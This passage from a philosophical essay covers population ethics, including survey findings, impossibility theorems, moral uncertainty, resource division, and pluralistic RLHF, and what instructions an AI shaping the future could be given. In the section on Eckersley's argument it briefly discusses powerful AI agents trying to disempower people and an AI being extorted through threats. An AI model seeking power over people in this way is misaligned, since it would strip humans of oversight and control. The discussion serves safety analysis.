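- They preferred the smaller civilisation when the larger one was at level 50, even if it contained a billion people and so had 500,000 times as much total happiness.

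Neither a simple average nor a simple total fits this pattern. A critical level somewhere above 50 fits better, as does a variable value view with a low ceiling on how much population size can add.

Some preferences were much stranger. Participants tended to think that a world of 1,000 people at −100 was worse than one with the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. Yet when asked in general terms, they said it was bad to create unhappy people even if this raised the average. Asking people to think carefully moved their answers modestly towards the total view. In a different experiment, the median ideal size for a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy was 100 people, although every view that counts suffering as bad implies an ideal size of zero.

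The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws the practical lesson in its title from the results. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people, however, grew stronger at larger sizes. This suggests that they were more concerned about vast misery than about missing out on vast happiness. But some participants mentioned worries about overcrowding, although the instructions ruled it out, and these worries would count against any large population, happy or unhappy.

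These findings are better evidence about how people think than about which view is true. In the experiment with the civilisation at level 100, Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of 622 recruits who couldn't say how someone at level zero would feel, though including them didn't change the pattern. The findings should still worry philosophers who appeal to what everyone finds obvious, since people's answers change with the framing and when they are asked to think harder.

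### Pleasure and pain in designed minds

Human experience may be a poor guide to what engineers could build. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium") and hardware that does the same for pain ("dolorium"). Shulman assumes by default, on grounds of symmetry, that the two would be equally efficient. Even if evolution made animals' worst pains more intense than their best pleasures, designers wouldn't have to copy that pattern.

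On the total view, a future's value depends heavily on how much happiness and how much suffering the same resources can produce. Suppose a civilisation devotes 99% of its resources to happiness and 1% to suffering. If each unit of resources produces as much suffering as it would happiness, the civilisation achieves 98% of the possible value. If each unit produces 99 times as much suffering as it would happiness, the two cancel out and the civilisation has no net value.

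Tomasik gives some support to the symmetry by listing what pleasure and pain do in a brain. Pain makes an animal want to stop what it is doing and teaches it not to repeat it, while pleasure makes it want to continue and teaches it to repeat. Many of these functions look like opposites, though other features, such as the hormones involved, don't. But this settles little, because a simple artificial agent can behave the same way wherever its neutral point lies. Suppose its rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 makes up for one of 0.3. If 1 is neutral, nearly everything the agent experiences is bad.

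Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is, and compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One candidate unit is the smallest difference a mind can notice. Engineers might then build hardware that registers an enormous number of tiny differences without suffering especially severely. Knutsson also points out that efficiency is separate from intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce a vast number of faint pleasures, and pain could still become much more intense than pleasure even if both took the same energy per unit. These are good objections to treating symmetry as a finding, but they don't favour the assumption that pain takes less energy per unit, which also requires defining a unit.

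In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding argues that the old pattern might persist even if designers could avoid it. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help artificial minds in a competitive future, and whoever built the most strongly motivated minds could win. This is compatible with Shulman's claim about what optimised hardware could do, because Vinding's argument is about what competition would select. The argument is weakest in its step from motivation to suffering, since a mind may need only a difference between better and worse states to be motivated, and both states could be above neutral. Nobody knows whether such minds would lose to ones driven by intense suffering.

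### How good are the best uses of resources?

Forethought also uses the survey of intense experiences to support its claim that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. Value per unit of resources would then have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are common enough to matter greatly.

The survey supports this claim less than it seems to, because it concerns how intense experiences can be, not how efficiently resources produce welfare. In the fixed-budget example, a life at level 10 is ten times as good as a life at level 1 but produces only about a fifth as much welfare per unit of resources. The human case is more encouraging, since the same brain supports both dull hours and ecstatic ones. But we don't know what it would take to keep a mind ecstatic, or to build one that could feel much greater happiness.

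Forethought adds that uncertainty about the tail is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. Suppose we give a 10% chance to a theory on which one use in 1,000 is vastly better than the typical use, and a 90% chance to a theory on which almost none are. Averaging the two, we should expect about one use in 10,000 to be vastly better, which is still enough to matter. This is a good reason to search for excellent uses, but not to be confident that ordinary uses miss most of the value, because there is still a 90% chance that they don't.

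### Which discoveries would matter to which view?

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes how much happiness a person thinks it takes to offset a unit of suffering from how much happiness that person expects there to be for each unit of suffering. Someone who expects four units of happiness for each unit of suffering should expect the future to be good on balance if they require three, but not if they require five. Research on designed minds can change the expected ratio, but the required ratio is a moral judgement, and measuring how intense experiences are doesn't determine it.

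The table shows how some possible discoveries would change the best plan in the fixed-budget example when one life in 1,000 goes wrong. One possible discovery is that happiness takes far fewer resources than the example assumes. A life at level w would then take 1 + w²/100 units, so a life at level 10 would take 2 units instead of 101.

| Discovery | Total view | Average view | Suffering weighted by 100 | Lexical view |
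|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.01 | 10 | about 2.42 | no lives |
| Lives can reach 1,000 at the usual cost | about 1.01 | 1,000 | about 2.42 | no lives |
| High welfare is cheap, with the cap still at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no lives |
| Failed lives end up at −1,000 | about 2.42 | 10 | no lives | no lives |

Higher peaks matter on the average view and the best-life view, but they matter on the total view only if they also take few resources to reach. If they do, the total and average views imply the same level of wellbeing for each life and differ only on how many lives there should be. Square-root prioritarians would still prefer more lives, each at a level of about 5.8.

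How bad the worst experiences are can matter as much as any extra moral weight on suffering. If failed lives are at −1,000, the best plan on the total view is the same as when they were at −10 and suffering had a weight of 100. If they are at −10,000, an empty universe is best even on the total view. So people who agree that happiness and suffering count equally could still disagree about whether to create anyone, if they disagree about how bad agony is.

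On a lexical view, happiness can't offset suffering at any exchange rate. Similarly, on a superiority view, no discovery about easily produced mild pleasures could make them outweigh friendship or knowledge. A reliable way to prevent every failure could, however, change the plan that a lexical view supports. A threshold view also depends on whether any life would cross the threshold, which is partly a question of fact.

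Tomasik suggests drawing that line by consent. On this proposal, suffering is beyond compensation if the person enduring it would, at that moment, give up all future happiness to make it stop. This gives a reason for where the threshold falls, and we could in principle investigate where that is. But someone experiencing extreme pleasure might equally accept any amount of later suffering to keep it going. Tomasik sides with the person in agony and accepts that there is no neutral way to judge between them.

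## What an AI could be told while the views disagree

Even with perfect measurements of pleasure and pain, people would disagree about whether any amount of mild pleasure, such as hearing muzak, can outweigh a great one, such as hearing Mozart, or whether any amount of bliss can outweigh torture. An AI that helped to plan the future would need some instruction while they disagreed. A formula that nobody had good reason to reject would be ideal, but a proof shows that no formula can meet even a short list of modest demands.

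### Five conditions that can't all hold

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, sets out five conditions for ranking populations, other things being equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight gain to one person can't outweigh losses to any number of others. For some number n, it is at least as good for n people to have excellent lives as for those n lives to be barely worth living and one other person to be slightly better off.
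- Non-Elitism: if one person is at some level and enough others are much lower, it is at least as good for all of them to be just below the first person's level. (This applies only when everyone else is within the same range of levels.)
- Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of people at some level below zero, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those people.
- Weak Quality Addition: for any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

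Earlier theorems of this kind had a condition that ruled out the Repugnant Conclusion, which some philosophers willingly accept. Weak Quality Addition rules out a worse kind of conclusion. For example, the total view implies that a million people with wellbeing of −10 and slightly more than a trillion at 0.1 are better than ten billion people at 10.

Part of the proof starts with some excellent lives and adds a few terrible ones. By Weak Non-Sadism, adding a huge number of lives barely worth living instead would have been at least as good. By repeated use of Non-Elitism, it is at least as good for everyone to be at one level just above those drab lives. By Egalitarian Dominance, a population of the same size at a slightly higher level is better still. So a vast drab population is better than the excellent lives with the terrible ones added. The other two conditions limit how much drab lives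 and slight gains can count against excellent lives, and Arrhenius proves that all five conditions together lead to a contradiction.

Each of the main views breaks at least one condition:

| View | A condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Total; square-root prioritarian without a critical level | Weak Quality Addition |
| Average; critical-level with k above zero | Weak Non-Sadism |
| Leximin | General Non-Extreme Priority |
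| Superiority views | Non-Elitism |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Egalitarian Dominance |

Arrhenius suggests that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the version with terrible lives by giving suffering more weight than happiness. A finite weight isn't enough, because adding more drab lives can still outweigh the suffering (about ten billion more if suffering counts a hundred times as much). An unlimited weight would work, but it violates General Non-Extreme Priority, since it implies that lifting one person from just below zero to neutral matters more than any number of excellent lives.

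Knutsson doesn't see this as a drawback, arguing that population ethics looks hopeless mainly to people who think a satisfactory theory must let happiness counterbalance other people's suffering. Defenders of superiority views can also question the theorem's assumption that finitely many slight steps lead from an excellent life to a terrible one. These replies are reasonable for people who already hold such views, but they won't persuade anyone else, and an AI's instructions have to work for those people too.

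### Should an AI be uncertain about its goal?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues from theorems like this that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function, or anything else that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty. The argument applies to simpler systems as well as to superintelligence, because a system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades some patients' length of life against other patients' quality of life or fertility.

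Letting the system learn its goal from people doesn't avoid the problem. If the system learns a complete ranking, the theorems apply to it just as they apply to a formula that somebody wrote down. Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the unpopular conclusions when there is so little agreement.

Eckersley proposes two alternatives. One is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. The other is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another.

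In the Mere Addition Paradox, A is 100 people with a wellbeing of 1.0, A+ adds 100 people at 0.4, and B is 200 people at 0.8. Many people think that A+ is no worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. A partial ranking can't keep two of these judgements and leave only the third open, because any two of them rule out the third. Eckersley proves that a partial ranking must leave at least two judgements open in any cycle like this.

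For the second alternative, suppose an AI gives equal probability to the total view, the average view and a convex view with an exponent of 4:

| View | A | A+ | B | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 140 | 160 | B, A+, A |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | A, B, A+ |
| Convex, exponent 4 | 100 | about 103 | about 82 | A+, A, B |

Each of the three popular judgements now has a probability of two thirds, and no set of probabilities can raise all three above that. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of them, so their probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be a third or more. In general, if n judgements form a cycle, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

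One objection is that uncertainty only moves the problem from ranking the populations to choosing between them. An AI that always switched to whichever population was more likely to be better would go from A to A+, from A+ to B, and from B back to A. If it looked for the population most likely to be the best of the three, it would find a three-way tie. Eckersley suggests that an AI in this position could ask for supervision, choose at random, do more research or look for a clearly better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. If the AI did nothing instead, that might be a terrible choice on the total view.

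The second part of Eckersley's case is about power. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful agents with uncertain goals won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. The first conjecture is plausible, since anyone else with power might get in the way of a very specific goal. The second seems much weaker, because an AI unsure whether to follow the total view or a critical-level view would have reason to gather resources on either. This uncertainty would make it hesitate about which lives to create, but not necessarily about who should control the galaxies.

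The theorems are a good reason for an AI to ask people before taking irreversible steps, but they don't determine how those people should answer.

### Averaging over the views

An AI could be told to score each option on every view and average the scores, giving more weight to the views we find more likely. This is difficult because the views don't share a scale.

Suppose we give the total and average views equal weight in the fixed-budget example, with a budget of a million. If one unit of total welfare counts the same as one unit of average welfare, the best level is practically 1, because the total view's numbers are so much larger. If we instead rescale both views so that an empty universe scores 0 and each view's best plan scores 1, the best level is 10. Eckersley points out that an exchange rate between the total and the average that looks sensible for today's population could leave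 the average with no influence once technology allowed a much larger population.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows how much can depend on the scale. Its example gives three views a probability of one third each. On the first, value has no limit in either direction, on the second it has limits in both, and on the third good has a limit but bad doesn't. The common-sense utopia is the happy civilisation confined to our solar system.

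| Future | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

We must choose between two policies. The safe one has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat "near-best" as the best feasible future and "dystopia" as the worst. There are then at least three ways to match the scales:

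- Extinction to best: all three views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, as in the table above.
- Equal variance: we stretch or shrink each view's scale until its values vary equally over some fixed range of possible outcomes.
- Pairwise comparison: we match views where they seem to agree. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit both count every bad in full, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. The two views with an upper limit agree about good futures, so the best future should be equally good on both. This makes the best future worth 10,000 on the view without limits and 1 on the others.

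| Way of matching | Safe policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | about 0.53 | about −333 |
| Equal variance, with the four futures equally likely beforehand | about 0.35 | about 0.46 |
| Pairwise comparison | about 167 | about 1,667 |

The values can be compared only within each row. Under the first method, the ambitious policy is far worse than extinction. Under the second, the two policies are close, and the safe one is slightly better on Forethought's own assumptions about the range of outcomes. Under the third, the ambitious policy is about ten times as good as the safe one. People could agree on the probability of every view and every outcome and still disagree completely about what to do.

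Forethought rejects the first method because it makes moral weights depend on astronomy. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have reduced the view without limits to less than a billionth of its previous influence on small, familiar choices, which is absurd.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equal variance, like several other methods that avoid comparing value between theories, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory we think might be true.

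Pairwise comparison is closer to Tarsney's approach in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*. He thinks the general methods all have apparently fatal flaws, so he looks for groups of theories that share enough principles to be compared. This approach seems the most promising, but here it gives the view without limits nearly all the influence. If we divide the remaining probability equally between the other two views, the ambitious policy stays ahead unless the view without limits has a probability below about 8%. People who hold either of the other views would have little reason to accept this as a compromise.

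### Dividing the resources

Another approach gives each view a share of the resources instead of a vote on how to use all of them. This works best when the views call for different amounts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a small group holds the total view. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. The minority would then give up only one part in 20 billion of what it wanted, and the majority would get nearly everything it wanted from its tiny share.

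Two sides can make a deal without working out how much a unit of value on one view is worth on the other, because each side only has to prefer the deal to no deal. The same resources can also serve more than one view. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create minds that have plenty of both.

Two people with different linear views have much less to gain from a deal. If each wants every galaxy for their own ideal kind of mind, they can do little more than split the galaxies between them. Compromise may even be harder between similar views than between very different ones. For example, two groups that both value worship but believe in different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

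Other views are harder to satisfy through trade because they depend on what happens in everyone's share. Suppose, in the fixed-budget example, that supporters of the total and average views each get half the budget. The first half creates lives at level 1 and the second creates lives at level 10, but the lives at level 1 are so numerous that the overall average is only about 1.17. Supporters of the average view would lose nearly everything they cared about, even though they used their half exactly as they wished. The best-life view, in contrast, needs only 101 units, and other people's lives can't make its result worse. Supporters of a lexical suffering-focused view would object to any share in which even one life might go wrong.

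Forethought thinks trade can lead to a great future only if several conditions hold. At least a small minority, perhaps one person in a million, must come to hold the correct view and want to act on it. That minority must also have some bargaining power, which it probably wouldn't have under a dictatorship or a small ruling group. Agreements must be enforceable, which advanced AI might make easier. And a majority must not be able to ban things that it doesn't value but a minority values highly.

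Threats could undo all of this. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less left for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would have preferred a world without Alice. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are.

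If even 1% of resources went to carrying out threats, someone who counts suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness could consider an otherwise happy future worse than an empty universe. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but isn't sure that groups with different values would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

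An AI without rivals could divide resources without bargaining by reserving a share for each view its designers thought plausible. This would remove threats made on behalf of different views, but it would also concentrate power in whoever chose the views.

### A floor against extreme suffering

Suffering-focused views are the hardest to satisfy with a share of the resources, so another proposal is to rule out extreme suffering first and leave everything else open. Averaging across moral views would do less for suffering-focused ones. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that someone uncertain between moral views should give bads such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods. In the fixed-budget example with one life in 1,000 going wrong, even a weight of ten raises the best level only from about 1.01 to 1.1.

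A floor could make outcomes slightly worse on the total view and much better on the others. Suppose a safeguard prevents all of these failures but uses an extra 0.1 units of resources per life. The total view's best plan would then be to create lives at about 1.05, which produces about 4% less welfare than its best plan without the safeguard. On a view that gives suffering a weight of 100, the total view's original plan is about 2% as good as the best plan without the safeguard, while its new plan is more than twice as good as that best plan.

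These figures depend on the safeguard taking little from each life. If it took one extra unit per life, the loss on the total view would be nearly 30%, and supporters of that view might reasonably refuse. A perfect safeguard is also unrealistic. A rule that allowed no chance of a terrible life would forbid creating anyone, so a usable floor has to include an acceptable level of risk, which people with lexical views won't like.

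It also matters whether the floor is a limit on what the AI may do or a goal for it to pursue. An AI that aimed to minimise extreme suffering everywhere might conclude that it should prevent all future life, and anyone could extort almost anything from it by threatening to torture someone. An AI that only refused to create lives of extreme suffering, or to help anyone else create them, would be much harder to extort. This narrower rule would leave some suffering unprevented, but it seems much safer.

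Almost everyone could accept a rule of this kind, including people who think happiness and suffering count equally. But it doesn't determine which of the permitted futures the AI should build, and designers would need to recognise extreme suffering in minds very unlike ours.

### Leaving the decision for later

We could also postpone the choice. MacAskill thinks committing to any particular vision of the ideal future today would be a great mistake. He uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very little risk of extinction, many different moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions. One version is a "long reflection", in which people would think these questions through before committing.

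Delay loses very little. An AI could follow this instruction now by helping to keep options open and refusing to help anyone make their own values permanent.

Forethought doubts the usual hope that people would eventually agree, even with superintelligent advisers to correct their mistakes. Its reason is that people who agree about health and wealth today could want very different things once a civilisation has plenty of both.

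Forethought compares reflection to a walk with random turns. Two people who start from the same place must still be close together after a few steps, but the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time. After a hundred times as much reflection, they would be ten times as far apart on average. The model leaves out anything that might pull people towards the truth, so it can't show that they will diverge, but it does show that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement.

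Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Most people today think modern values are better than older ones, but modern values shaped that judgement. Some of the progress also happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens can't do that, nor can digital minds designed never to complain, and people who don't exist yet can't protest being left out.

If there are no moral facts, Forethought sees even less reason to expect agreement. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which physical structures produce them. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust a strong intuition over a simple theory. Different choices could lead them to different conclusions.

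Postponing the decision is worthwhile even without agreement, because it gives people time to correct factual mistakes and find trades. But an AI would need more instruction than that, because the people who eventually decide may disagree as much as we do, and somebody would then need a rule for combining their judgements.

### Rules already built into AI training

Developers already use such rules, though for much smaller questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers from a language model. A reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

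When raters disagree, a single reward model in effect averages their preferences, so larger groups count for more. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that an AI trained with such a reward model must fall short of what a group wants by at least some amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks.

Their alternative applies maximin to groups of raters. An algorithm sorts the raters into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each. At every step of training, the method finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model in that group's favour:

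$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ F_u(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the language model, F_u is its expected reward according to group u, and the last term penalizes moving too far from the original model.

In the larger of two sets of experiments, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing.

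Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better on three pairs of preferences.

| Pair of groups | Maximin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
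| Second | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The second figure in each cell is for the group in the minority in the ten-to-one case. Maximin helped that group a lot without making the majority worse off. But much of the improvement came from treating the groups equally, since a single reward model trained on equal groups also did far better for the minority. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

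*MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining models already trained on different preferences, connects maximin with another common method, maximising a weighted sum of rewards. If two groups have rewards of 3 and 1, the weighted sum is lowest when all the weight is on the second, worse-off group, and it then equals that group's reward of 1. Maximin therefore amounts to choosing the weights that make the sum as low as possible and then training the model to raise it.

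These methods aggregate preferences about answers, not welfare. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. A rater who wanted a short review and got a long one isn't badly off in any sense that matters to a prioritarian, and may well have a better life than a rater who got the review they wanted.

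The data don't show which group is worst off by its own standards. The reward models learn only from differences between answers. If we added 5 to every reward in one group's model, it would predict the same choices, but a different group might now have the lowest reward. Maximin requires comparing reward levels between groups, so developers need a further assumption to make those comparisons.

The raters are also all people who exist now. A rule that balances their preferences does not specify how many people there should be, and it gives no vote to animals, future people or digital minds. Eckersley warns that an AI that learns its goals by pooling existing people's preferences may already be committed to moral views that favour those people, and perhaps to a "dictatorship of the present".
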